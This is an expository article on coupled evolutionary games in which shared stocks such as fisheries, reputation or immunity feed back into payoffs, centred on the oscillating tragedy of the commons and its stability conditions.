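# Games that change as they are played: shared resources, reputation and Goodhart's law in multi-agent systems

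## Games whose payoffs depend on what was played before

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In its simplest models, the same choices always bring the same rewards. In many real situations, the rewards also depend on earlier choices. When a fishing fleet takes a heavy catch one year, fewer fish remain to breed, and the next year an hour at sea brings in less for everybody, including the crews that held back. A merchant who cheats customers loses trust that later sales would have relied on. A school that drills its pupils for one exam makes the exam a poorer guide to what they know.

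Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, gives the example of Georges Bank, a fishing ground about 150 miles off New England. By 1989 overfishing had cut catches of cod, flounder and haddock there to a quarter of their 1960s level. Because of this earlier fishing, a crew deciding how hard to fish in 1989 faced different payoffs from a crew in the 1960s.

### Hardin's herders

The best-known account of overuse of a shared resource is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin, who took the example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Hardin describes a pasture open to all, where each herder considers adding one more animal. The herder keeps all the proceeds from that animal, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage from the extra grazing, because all the herders share it. Each herder therefore gains by adding an animal,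 and they all keep doing so until the pasture fails.

For this to be a tragedy, the extra animal must also do more damage to the group than it earns, a condition missing from Hardin's figures. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage, spread evenly among them. The owner gains 0.8, the other nine lose 1.8 between them, and the group loses 1 overall.

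Ostrom restates the story for two herders whose meadow can feed only so many animals. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they like, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore earns one unit more by overgrazing than by holding back, whatever the neighbour does.

### The prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs

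Ostrom's numbers make a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here a cooperator is an agent who holds back, and a defector is one who takes more for private gain. A payoff matrix is a table of what a player earns for each combination of choices. A standard version, which Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, take as their starting point, has these values for the player who picks the row:

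| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection, which earns each player 1, is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone.

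That argument assumes two players who reason. Evolutionary game theory replaces them with a large population in which successful behaviour spreads. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists learning, copying and inheritance among the ways it can spread. The paper's main tool is replicator dynamics, under which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

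Let x be the share of cooperators, and let members of the population meet at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 3x on average. A defector earns 5x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The population's average payoff is a mixture of these two, weighted by x and 1 − x, so a cooperator's distance from the average is (1 − x) times the gap between cooperators and defectors. The rule becomes

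dx/dt = x(1 − x)[3x − (1 + 4x)] = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

For every x strictly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is negative, so cooperators die out from any mixed start. They decline quickly, from 90 percent of the population to 10 percent in about three units of time. Over that period the average payoff falls steadily from 2.89 to 1.29, even though defectors do better than cooperators at every moment.

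This outcome depends on the payoff table. Weitz and colleagues also consider the game with the two rows exchanged, so that cooperators earn 5 or 1 and defectors earn 3 or 0. The equation is then the same but without the minus sign, and cooperators take over from any starting mix of the two.

Apart from the trivial case in which nothing changes, Hofbauer and Sigmund list three outcomes for two strategies with a fixed payoff table: one strategy drives out the other, the two settle at a stable mixture, or whichever strategy starts above some threshold wins. Lasting cycles cannot occur because the state of the population is a single number, x, and the equation gives each value of x only one direction of change. To return to an earlier value, x would have to pass some point in both directions. With three strategies, this restriction no longer applies, and in rock-paper-scissors the shares can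 cycle forever although the payoffs never change. A cycle alone therefore does not prove that the payoffs are changing.

### Stocks and coupled games

A stock is a quantity that past actions have raised or lowered and that affects present payoffs. Fish in a bay are a stock, as are a seller's good name and the accuracy of a score. Write n for its state, from 0 when it is empty or worthless to 1 when it is full. A coupled game is a game in which actions move a stock and the stock moves the payoffs. With two strategies it takes the form

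dx/dt = x(1 − x)[cooperators' payoff at (x, n) − defectors' payoff at (x, n)]

dn/dt = ε × [growth or loss of the stock at (x, n)].

The top equation is the replicator equation again, with a payoff table that depends on n. The bottom equation describes how the stock grows or shrinks under the current mix of behaviour. The number ε is how fast the stock changes relative to strategies, so it is small for a forest whose users revise their habits every year. Agents who follow the top equation are myopic because they respond to current payoffs and ignore their own effect on the stock. Agents who look ahead need a different model.

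In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns 3x, where x is the share of cooperators, so cooperators earn less as they become rarer. This is not a coupled game, because the payoff table is fixed and x alone determines what everyone earns. Once there is a stock, two populations with the same x can face different payoffs because they have different pasts. The simplest version of a model in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) falls just outside the definition, because strategies alter the payoffs at once and nothing carries over from earlier play.

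The stock can also be something people don't harvest, such as a population's immunity, which runs down when people refuse a vaccine. Weitz and colleagues point to outbreaks of preventable childhood diseases in Northern California, which researchers have linked to parents' decisions not to vaccinate. An outbreak then changes what parents who decide later stand to gain from the vaccine.

### Repeated games, outside change and Hardin's pasture

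The past also matters in a repeated game, but only through what the players remember. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* defines it as one stage game played many times, with the same conditions and rules in each round, by players who can see what happened before. They may reward a partner who cooperated earlier and punish one who did not, but the payoffs on offer stay the same. Replacing all the players with strangers who know nothing of the earlier rounds would show the difference. A repeated game would start afresh, whereas a new crew on an overfished bank would still find few fish.

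A game can include both memory and a stock. In a stochastic game, the players' actions, sometimes along with chance, decide which of several games they play next. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs who move between a better and a worse prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1. In one example, it raises the partner's payoff by 1.8 in the better state and 1.3 in the worse one, so two cooperators earn 0.8 each in the better state and 0.3 each in the worse. The pair stays in the better state only while both cooperate, and any defection sends them to the worse one for a round. This is a coupled game whose stock has two levels and whose players also remember the previous round. Models with a gradually changing environment have mostly left out memory, and *Adaptive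 dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) studies the two together.

Payoffs can also change for reasons unrelated to the players. Stollmeier and Nagler (2018), in *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs*, study the case where the food supply changes with the seasons. In their example, hawks fight over food and doves share it. With food worth 1 and an injury costing 1.5, the population settles at two thirds hawks. If the values fluctuate strongly enough around the same averages, doves become the majority. This happens because growth multiplies from season to season, and in this game the fluctuations hurt hawks more than doves. A population that is multiplied by 1.5 in one season and 0.6 in the next ends at 0.9 of its starting size, even though the average factor is 1.05.

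So an outside change such as winter can alter behaviour a good deal even when behaviour has no effect on the environment. A record in which behaviour and environment change together therefore doesn't show whether the two are coupled. They are coupled only if the environment would have changed differently had the players acted differently.

In a coupled game, the payoffs depend on the state of the system. Hardin's argument does not go that far. His pasture deteriorates, but the herder's payoff for adding an animal stays at nearly +1 against a fraction of −1, even though an extra animal would starve on bare ground and the +1 would be gone. Elsewhere in the essay, Hardin applies a similar idea to ethics, concluding that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. His example is a plainsman 150 years earlier, who could kill a bison, eat only the tongue and waste nothing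 of importance, whereas the same act would appal people with only a few thousand bison left.

Scarcity may make restraint more attractive, because little is left worth catching, or less attractive, because rare fish sell for a higher price. Modelers therefore have to specify how it changes the payoffs.

People can also change their payoffs by agreement. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) points out that Hardin's logic depends on assumptions about human motives, the rules of access and the character of the resource. Ostrom argues against taking the rules for granted with the example of the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked out a rota over more than a decade of trial and error. They draw lots for named fishing spots each September and move along by one spot every day, so that everyone gets a turn at the best places. The fishers' decision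 to adopt the rota, rather than the accumulated effect of past catches, changed what a fisher could gain by racing for a good spot. The two equations above don't include changes made by agreement unless the modeller adds them.

### Three kinds of stock

The simplest case is a physical resource. A later chapter of Ostrom's book, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, distinguishes the resource system, a stock such as a fishing ground or a groundwater basin, from the flow of units people take out of it, such as tons of fish or cubic meters of water. A renewable resource lasts as long as average withdrawal does not exceed average replenishment. For a fishery, n could be the weight of living fish divided by the weight the water would support without fishing.

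A reputation is also a stock when it changes what its owner can earn. Honest dealing builds it up, and cheating uses it up for a quick profit. If n is the share of buyers willing to pay in advance, a high n gives the seller both more business and more people to cheat. The difference from a repeated game is small here. A public rating that strangers consult is a stock because it would survive the replacement of every buyer, whereas one buyer's grudge against one seller is ordinary memory.

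The third kind is the informativeness of a measure, which is how much a score reveals about the thing it stands for. For an exam, n could be the correlation between results and real knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who games the exam gains a little and makes the results slightly less useful to employers, who may then give them less weight. Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, concerns this kind of loss.

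The players can also be software agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) counts feedback loops and cyclic behaviour among the dangers of AI systems that adapt to one another, and lists difficulty in forming trust or reputation as another risk factor.

### Reading a diagram of x and n

A coupled game with two strategies has two changing quantities, which can be plotted in a square. The horizontal axis is x, which runs from no cooperators at the left edge to all cooperators at the right. The vertical axis is n, which runs from an empty stock at the bottom to a full one at the top. Each point in the square fully describes the game at one moment. For example, the top left corner represents a population of defectors who still have a full stock to exploit.

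The square has no time axis, so the system's change over time appears as a path, with arrows showing the direction of travel. An arrow points leftward where defectors earn more than cooperators and downward where the stock is shrinking. When ε is small, the mix of strategies changes much faster than the stock, so the arrows are nearly horizontal except where the two strategies earn nearly the same or one of them has almost vanished. The system has a rest point wherever neither the mix of strategies nor the stock is changing.

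The payoffs of Hardin's herders don't depend on the state of the pasture, n, so the arrows lean left at every height. As defectors take over and the grass disappears, the path drops towards the bottom left corner. When the payoffs do depend on n, arrows at different heights can lean in opposite directions, and a path may turn round.

In the long run, such a path may settle at a rest point, cycle, or collapse. The most important rest point in what follows is an interior equilibrium, where both strategies survive and the stock is neither full nor empty. In a cycle, restraint and plenty give way to overuse and scarcity, then return. In a collapse, the path reaches the bottom edge, where the stock is gone, and stays there however behaviour later changes.

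The remaining possibility is that the outcome depends on where the system starts, which is a property of the whole square rather than of any single path. A boundary divides the square, and paths that start on one side end up somewhere different from paths that start on the other. A system with two such outcomes is bistable. If one outcome is a healthy stock and the other is collapse, two villages with the same rules and the same species of fish can end up in opposite conditions because one started with fewer fish.

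On a plot against time, a system that comes to rest appears as two lines that level off, and one that cycles appears as two waves, usually out of step. A single record cannot show whether the outcome depends on the starting point, because it follows only one path. A short record can also be misleading, because the falling half of a slow cycle looks just like a collapse.

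## Cycles between restraint and overuse of a resource

Hardin's herders gain as much from an extra animal on bare ground as on rich grass. Weitz and colleagues assume instead that the advantage of overuse reverses when the resource runs low. Overuse then depletes the resource until restraint becomes the better strategy, and restraint lets the resource recover until overuse is the better strategy again. This cycle can repeat endlessly, which they call an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

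### The model and its loop

The model has two payoff tables, one for an empty stock (subscript 0) and one for a full stock (subscript 1). At a stock level n between 0 and 1, each payoff is a weighted average of the two, so two cooperators each earn (1 − n)R₀ + nR₁. With a full stock, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which T₁ > R₁ and P₁ > S₁. With an empty stock, both inequalities reverse (R₀ > T₀ and S₀ > P₀), so holding back gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

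Strategies follow the replicator equation, and the stock follows

dn/dt = ε n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

In the bracketed term, cooperators rebuild the stock at rate θ and defectors deplete it at rate 1, so the stock grows when x is above 1/(1 + θ) and shrinks when x is below it. With θ = 2, for example, one cooperator offsets the damage done by two defectors. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1 and slows its change near either limit.

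Suppose the stock is low and most agents are holding back. The system then goes through four steps:

1. Restraint restores the stock, and the path in the square of x and n climbs the right-hand side.
2. Once the stock is plentiful, defectors earn more than cooperators. Defection spreads and the path crosses to the left.
3. With few cooperators remaining, the stock shrinks and the path drops down the left-hand side.
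4. Scarcity makes restraint the better-paid choice again, cooperators spread, and the path returns to the lower right.

The path runs anticlockwise. The sizes of the payoffs determine whether the loop repeats exactly, widens or shrinks towards a rest point.

### When the two tables mirror each other

The simplest case uses the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1) for the full stock, and the same table with its rows exchanged for the empty one. At stock level n, a cooperator earns 5 − 2n against a cooperator and 1 − n against a defector. A defector earns 3 + 2n and n. Averaging over random meetings and subtracting gives the cooperators' advantage:

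(2 − 4n)x + (1 − 2n)(1 − x) = (1 − 2n)(1 + x).

With θ = 2 the two equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = ε n(1 − n)(3x − 1).

Inside the square, x stops changing only at n = 1/2 and n stops changing only at x = 1/3, so the only interior equilibrium is (1/3, 1/2). The share of cooperators there is 1/(1 + θ) regardless of the payoffs, because at any other share the stock would change. If cooperators restore the stock more effectively, their equilibrium share therefore falls, while a better reward for restraint raises the equilibrium stock but not the share of cooperators.

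To see what happens elsewhere, Weitz and colleagues divide one equation by the other and integrate, which yields a quantity that never changes along a path. For these numbers it can be written as

n(1 − n) × [x(1 − x)/(1 + x)²]^ε.

Differentiating two logarithms confirms this. The logarithm of n(1 − n) changes at the rate (1 − 2n)/[n(1 − n)] times dn/dt, which is ε(1 − 2n)(3x − 1). The logarithm of x(1 − x)/(1 + x)² has the derivative (1 − 3x)/[x(1 − x)(1 + x)] with respect to x, and multiplying that by dx/dt gives its rate of change, −(1 − 2n)(3x − 1). Multiplying the second rate by ε and adding the first gives zero.

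The conserved quantity is largest at the rest point, where it equals about 0.203 if ε = 0.1, and it falls to zero at every edge of the square. Points with equal values form closed rings, like contour lines round a single hill. Each path stays on its ring, which has no rest point on it, so the path goes round forever. Such a ring is called a neutral orbit, and its size depends only on the starting point. A disturbance moves the system to another ring, and the system does not return to the original one.

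Near the rest point the loops are almost ellipses, and their period follows from a standard approximation. Write u for x − 1/3 and v for n − 1/2, and keep only terms proportional to u or v:

du/dt = −(16/27)v and dv/dt = (3/4)εu.

Together these give d²u/dt² = −(4/9)εu, the equation of a weight on a spring, with period 2π/(⅔√ε) = 3π/√ε. For ε = 0.1 the period is about 30 units of strategy time, about ten times as long as cooperation takes to collapse in the game with fixed payoffs.

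Larger loops are slower and far more extreme. Weitz and colleagues plot five starting points for ε = 0.1, and the conserved quantity gives the limits of each loop:

| Start (x, n) | Range of cooperators' share | Range of stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.69 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.013 to 0.95 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| 0.80, 0.15 | 0.00006 to 0.9998 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
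| 0.90, 0.01 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to almost 1 | 0.0085 to 0.9915 |

The widest loop takes roughly 150 units of time. On every loop, the stock n averages exactly 1/2 over a full turn and the share of cooperators x averages exactly 1/3. The logarithm of n/(1 − n) changes at the rate ε(3x − 1) and must return to its starting value, so 3x − 1 must average zero. The same reasoning applied to x gives the average of n. Although the average stock is the same on every loop, the stock falls much lower on a wide loop than on a narrow one.

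Oddly, two cooperators in this example earn 5 each from an empty stock and only 3 each from a full one. This doesn't affect the paths, because the replicator equation uses only the difference between the two strategies' payoffs. Adding 4 to every payoff from a full stock would make two cooperators better off with a full stock than an empty one, without changing any of the loops.

### When the tables do not match

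Exact mirror symmetry is a special case. In general four differences matter. With an empty stock, a lone cooperator among defectors gains S₀ − P₀ by holding back, and a cooperator among cooperators gains R₀ − T₀. With a full stock, the gain from defecting is P₁ − S₁ among defectors and T₁ − R₁ among cooperators. Weitz and colleagues prove that the interior equilibrium is unstable when

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

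They give one example on each side of this line, both with θ = 2. The examples differ most in how much a defector gains among cooperators when the stock is full, which is 0.5 in one and 3 in the other.

| Example | Empty stock: R₀, S₀, T₀, P₀ | Full stock: R₁, S₁, T₁, P₁ | Left side | Right side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak temptation | 3.5, 1, 2, 0.75 | 4, 1, 4.5, 1.25 | 0.25/0.5 = 0.50 | 0.25/1.5 = 0.17 | widening cycle |
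| Strong temptation | 3.5, 1, 2, 0.05 | 4, 1, 7, 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.95/1.5 = 0.63 | settles |
| Mirror image | 5, 1, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | neutral orbits |

A stronger temptation to defect produces smaller swings in the stock. When the gain from defecting is large, defectors multiply as soon as the stock passes its equilibrium level, and they stop its rise early. When the gain is small, the stock can fill almost completely before behaviour changes, and the correction is correspondingly large.

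The payoffs near the rest point lead to the same conclusion. If a few more agents start cooperating, the disturbance grows when this raises cooperators' payoff relative to defectors', because more agents then follow, and dies away when it lowers that relative payoff. With weak temptation, the rest point is (1/3, 2/3) and the relative payoff rises with x at a slope of 0.25. With strong temptation, the rest point is near (1/3, 0.40) and the slope is about −0.48. In the mirror-image game, the slope is exactly zero.

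The strong-temptation game settles at a rest point where everyone earns about 1.9, less than half of the 4 that each would earn in a population of cooperators with a full stock.

In the unstable case, Weitz and colleagues prove that paths spiral outward towards the edges of the square and approach a heteroclinic cycle, which connects a ring of unstable rest points, here the four corners. The paths pass near each corner in turn and stay longer there on every round. The stays lengthen because cooperators become rarer the longer defectors have a full stock, and so need more time to recover once the stock has gone.

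How quickly the rounds lengthen depends on the same four differences. Dividing the left side of the condition by the right gives an index that *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) uses to test whether the ring of corners attracts. It does when the index is above 1. For weak temptation the index is 3, so each round eventually lasts about three times as long as the one before, and the lowest point of the stock is roughly cubed each time. If the lowest point is 1 percent in one round, it will be about a millionth in the next and 10⁻¹⁸ in the one after.

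A real fishery could not recover from a stock of 10⁻¹⁸. In *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, Lin and Weitz (2019) simulated 10,000 individuals rather than a continuous share x. Runs that should have approached a heteroclinic cycle ended on the boundary of the square instead, and chance births and deaths could carry neutral orbits there too. Once the last cooperator is gone, nothing in the model can restore cooperation, and the defectors deplete the stock permanently. Oscillations in a finite population may therefore end this way after a few rounds, unless newcomers or individuals trying other strategies keep reintroducing cooperation.

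Neutral orbits are also fragile because they require the two ratios to be exactly equal. In the mirror-image game, raising the payoff for mutual defection with a full stock from 1 to 2 turns them into a heteroclinic cycle. Changing how agents copy one another can also destroy them, as the title of *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) indicates. A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby paths approach. Noise can dampen the cycles. Chen and colleagues let the amount of resource that agents can reach fluctuate randomly around n. In their approximation, the fluctuations act like a small bonus for whichever strategy is in the minority, and the neutral orbits become spirals into the rest point. For the version with mutual defection worth 2, their formula requires much stronger noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.68 on a scale where the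 full stock is 1 (for θ = 1 and the weak selection they assume).

So we should not expect to find a true neutral orbit in nature. The mirror-image game is useful because it marks the border between cycles that widen and cycles that shrink. This border does not depend on the relative speed ε in this model, although it does in other models.

### Paying people to hold back

Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, treat the payoffs when the stock is empty as something a government can set, for instance by subsidizing lower use. The government can then use the stability condition to design the subsidy.

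In the weak-temptation game, the right side of the condition is 0.25/1.5, and it must exceed 0.50 for the system to settle. A payment only to people who hold back while those around them do not would raise S₀, and it would need to be above 0.5. A flat payment to everyone who holds back when the stock is empty would raise R₀ and S₀ equally, and it would need to be above 1. A payment only to people who hold back among others doing the same would raise R₀ alone and make the cycles widen faster, because it would speed up the swing to restraint after it had begun, whereas the system needs the swing to start earlier.

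### Does scarcity reward restraint?

All of this assumes that when the stock is low, holding back is better for the individual, not only for the group.

Vaccination is probably the most convincing human case. Immunity is the shared resource, and parents who vaccinate their children are the cooperators. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* describes the same loop. High coverage makes a disease rare, so it seems less of a threat and fewer people get vaccinated, until an outbreak leads them to start again. An earlier model, summarised in *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, predicts that uptake will swing when people copy each other, and will swing more when they think the vaccine is risky.

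Recent measles outbreaks fit the last step of the loop. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that during a South Carolina outbreak of 997 cases, vaccinations against measles, mumps and rubella rose by 31.1 percent statewide and by 93.6 percent in Spartanburg County, the centre of the outbreak. The model predicts a larger rise where the danger is greater, but health workers concentrating their efforts there could also explain it. In New Mexico uptake rose by 55 percent during a 99-case outbreak, but CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year’s outbreak* (2026) attributes the increase to a public health campaign. Officials who run a campaign change the game from outside, which is different from parents responding to a changed risk.

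A rise in vaccinations can also add little to the stock of immunity. *Sociodemographic inequalities in the epidemiology and vaccine uptake within a large outbreak* reports that first-dose coverage among people aged 1 to 25 in Birmingham, England, rose by 1.1 percentage points in the outbreak period of 2023–24 and by 0.6 points in a comparison period. The increase was nearly twice as large during the outbreak, but the difference was only half a point of coverage, even with catch-up campaigns and clinics in schools. Immunity builds up over many years of births and vaccinations, so it changes slowly even though behaviour can change within weeks.

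Some people may not respond to an outbreak at all. *Initial Public Health Response to a Measles Outbreak* describes a close-knit community in West Texas in early 2025 where vaccination rates were low and many members distrusted outside institutions. Parents who doubt the vaccine or the people offering it may not see vaccination as the better choice even during an outbreak.

The assumption that restraint is the better strategy when a resource is depleted is harder to defend for fish, water and pasture, because scarcity can also set off a race for what is left. *超越公地悲剧的合作演化*, a Chinese-language review of this field by Chen, Wu and Guan, cites a study of fishing decisions in which mounting competition made the collective outcome markedly worse. Where the assumption is false, the fourth step of the loop can fail and the stock may never recover.

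The example that inspired the model has a similar weakness. Lake Lanier supplies water to Atlanta. According to Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, each shortage brings appeals to save water, and some counties impose restrictions. Once the crisis passes, water use rebounds until the next shortage. This looks like the model's cycle, but some of the restraint is compulsory, and the lake recovers partly because of rain.

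### What restores the stock?

In the stock equation, cooperators rebuild what defectors use up. Microbes that release enzymes come close to this. A producer cell spends energy making an enzyme that breaks down food outside the cell, and neighbours that make none can eat the products. Weitz and colleagues suggest that producers may have the advantage when the shared good is scarce and that non-producers take over once it is abundant. Producers can have that advantage only if they keep enough of the products to make up for the energy they spend, which seems more plausible when other food is scarce.

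Immunity fits this pattern less neatly because both vaccination and measles itself add to it. People who recover from measles are usually immune afterwards, so in an outbreak the unvaccinated defectors also restore part of the stock, though with terrible harm. For antibiotics, another of Georgia Tech's examples, reduced use restores effectiveness only if susceptible bacteria outcompete resistant ones when treatment becomes rarer.

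A fishing crew that stays in port adds to the stock only indirectly, by leaving more fish to breed. The model's expression θx − (1 − x) equals θ − (1 + θ)(1 − x), which one can read as natural growth at rate θ minus the damage done by defectors. The model multiplies both parts by n(1 − n). This factor suits the growth of a fish population, which slows as the stock nears its maximum. Applied to the damage, however, it implies that defectors remove nothing from a completely full fishing ground, where catches would in reality be largest. One of the four long pauses in the heteroclinic cycle, the one with defectors and a full stock, depends on this feature.

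In the model, everyone also shares the same stock. When Lin and Weitz placed individuals on a grid and let the resource vary from place to place, the whole population no longer rose and fell together. When the resource did not spread, waves of cooperators moved outward, leaving restored patches behind them for defectors to invade. When it spread moderately, small groups of cooperators moved about with defectors in pursuit. In these simulations, the whole system kept oscillating only when the resource evened out instantly across the grid, a condition that a lake comes closer to meeting than a pasture does.

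A stock that changes on its own, such as fish that breed whatever the fleet decides, needs a different equation. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) provide a more general one in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. Cycles can still occur. In *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, Sarkar (2023) gives the fish their own growth rate and natural predators, adds inspections and punishment for overfishing, and still finds an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

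## What makes a cycle last or die out

In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the payoffs alone determine whether the swings between restraint and overuse widen or shrink, regardless of how fast the stock changes. Speed does matter when the stock also recovers or decays by itself, as when fish breed or pollution breaks down. The same payoffs can then produce an endless cycle if the stock changes slowly and a steady state if it changes quickly.

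### The forces near an equilibrium

A coupled game tends to rotate around its interior equilibrium because more cooperators make the stock grow, but a larger stock makes cooperators less common.

These pushes explain why the system turns, but not whether its swings grow. That depends on the effect of each variable on itself. Write u for the small distance between x and its equilibrium value, and v for the same distance in n. Close to the equilibrium, the two equations of a coupled game reduce to

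du/dt = au − bv

dv/dt = cu − dv.

The table of these four effects is the Jacobian:

| | Extra cooperators (u) | Extra stock (v) |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on growth of cooperators** | a | −b |
| **Effect on growth of the stock** | c | −d |

The opposing pushes are b and c, and both are positive. The number a is positive if the payoff from holding back, relative to overuse, rises as more people hold back. The number d is positive if the stock corrects itself, so that a stock above its equilibrium level shrinks even if nobody changes behaviour.

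Combining the two equations to remove v gives

d²u/dt² = −(bc − ad)u − (d − a)du/dt.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with stiffness bc − ad and friction d − a. The swings shrink when d is larger than a, because friction is positive, and grow when a is larger than d, because friction is negative. The stiffness is the Jacobian's determinant, and a − d, the sum of the two self-effects, is its trace. If ad is larger than bc, the stiffness is negative, and the system moves away from the equilibrium without circling it.

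The mirror-image game from the previous section has a = 0 and d = 0, so its friction is exactly zero and its orbits are neutral. The weak-temptation game has a ≈ 0.056 and d = 0, so its swings grow.

Swings cannot keep growing at the same rate, because this approximation holds only near the equilibrium. If the system is pushed back inward farther out, its path approaches a closed loop, called a limit cycle, between the region where swings grow and the region where they shrink. The switch from settling to cycling is called a Hopf bifurcation. *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions for it. At the threshold, the system must rotate without its swings growing or shrinking, and the growth rate must pass through zero at a nonzero speed as the parameter changes.

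In the gentle (supercritical) form of the bifurcation, a stable loop starts tiny and grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so going four times as far past it doubles the swing. In the abrupt (subcritical) form, there is no small stable loop for the system to settle into, so it jumps straight to large swings.

### Stocks that correct themselves

Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, in the *Supplementary Information for “Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks”*, analyse a decaying stock and a renewing one. Their example of a decaying stock is a pollutant that everyone emits, defectors more than cooperators, and that breaks down at a constant rate. Let n measure cleanliness, with n = 1 for the pollution level that results if everyone cooperates and n = 0 for the level that results if everyone defects. If we choose the unit of speed suitably, the equation for the stock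 becomes

dn/dt = ε(x − n).

For any fixed share of cooperators x, the stock moves towards n = x and stops there.

The renewing stock is a fish population with a natural growth rate and a maximum size. The equation has the same form, but it is multiplied by a factor that falls as fish become scarcer, because fewer fish produce fewer young. A value of n = 0 means the stock is down to the level that remains when everyone fishes hard, not that there are no fish left.

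The payoffs enter through four differences, the same four as in the stability condition of Weitz and colleagues. Tilman and his co-authors read them as incentives to lead or to follow a change of behaviour. Their example gives them these values:

| Incentive | Stock | What the others do | Payoff difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead overuse | full | hold back | T₁ − R₁ | 2 |
| Follow overuse | full | overuse | P₁ − S₁ | 1 |
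| Lead restraint | depleted | overuse | S₀ − P₀ | 1 |
| Follow restraint | depleted | hold back | R₀ − T₀ | 3 |

When both incentives to lead are positive, a limit cycle also requires that both incentives to follow be positive, that their product exceed the product of the incentives to lead, and that the speed ε be below a critical value. The condition on the products is the instability condition of Weitz and colleagues, multiplied out, while the condition on ε is new. Tilman and colleagues prove that oscillations persist when all the conditions hold, and their simulations show stable limit cycles. With both incentives to lead positive, they found no cycles when any of the other conditions failed, although they could prove that there are none in only some of those cases.

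### Finding the critical speed

In the example, the products are 1 × 3 = 3 for following and 2 × 1 = 2 for leading, so the payoffs allow a cycle. The advantage of cooperators over defectors is

(1 − n)[3x + (1 − x)] − n[2x + (1 − x)] = 1 + 2x − n(2 + 3x).

At the interior equilibrium this advantage is zero and n = x. Substituting x for n gives 1 − 3x² = 0, so x = n = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

An extra cooperator changes the advantage at the rate 2 − 3n, which at the equilibrium is 2 − √3, or about 0.268. The replicator equation multiplies this by x(1 − x), which is about 0.244, so a is exactly √3 − 5/3, or about 0.065. The stock equation gives d = ε. The swings therefore grow if ε is below 0.065 and shrink if it is above. The stiffness is about 0.845ε, which is positive at every speed, so only the sign of the friction changes at the threshold.

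Above the threshold, at ε = 0.1, one turn takes about 22 units of strategy time, and each swing is about 31 percent smaller than the one before. Below it, at ε = 0.05, a turn takes about 31 units, and small swings grow by about 27 percent per turn until they reach the limit cycle.

The value of a can be positive even if following yields more than leading in only one direction. In this example, overuse yields 2 for a leader and only 1 for a follower, which works against a cycle. But restraint yields only 1 for a leader and 3 for a follower, which favors a cycle and has the stronger effect. Once restraint starts to spread, it draws in more agents than the state of the stock alone would justify, and the stock overshoots.

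Making the stock change even more slowly enlarges the cycle, but only up to a limit. Under a standard approximation for very slow stocks, which treats each change of strategy as almost instantaneous, the stock swings between about 0.28 and 0.81. In the widening cycles of Weitz and colleagues, the stock's lowest point gets closer to zero on every round. The difference arises because a clean environment gets dirty at full speed in this model when everyone pollutes, while in theirs defectors remove nothing from a completely full stock.

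The share of cooperators is less well protected. Under the same approximation, it falls to roughly one in a million during the overuse phase when ε = 0.01, so a village of a few hundred people would lose its last cooperator.

With other payoffs, a slow stock can also end a cycle. Tilman and colleagues consider games in which players lose by leading overuse but gain by leading restraint. In one example, the incentive is −1/8 for leading overuse, 4 for following it, 2 for leading restraint and 1 for following it. The interior equilibrium is stable when ε is above about 0.26, and somewhat slower stocks allow a limit cycle. With a very slow stock, the swings become so wide that the system reaches full restraint and stays there, because nobody gains by being the first to leave. If players instead gain by leading overuse and lose by leading restraint, a wide swing can end in permanent overuse.

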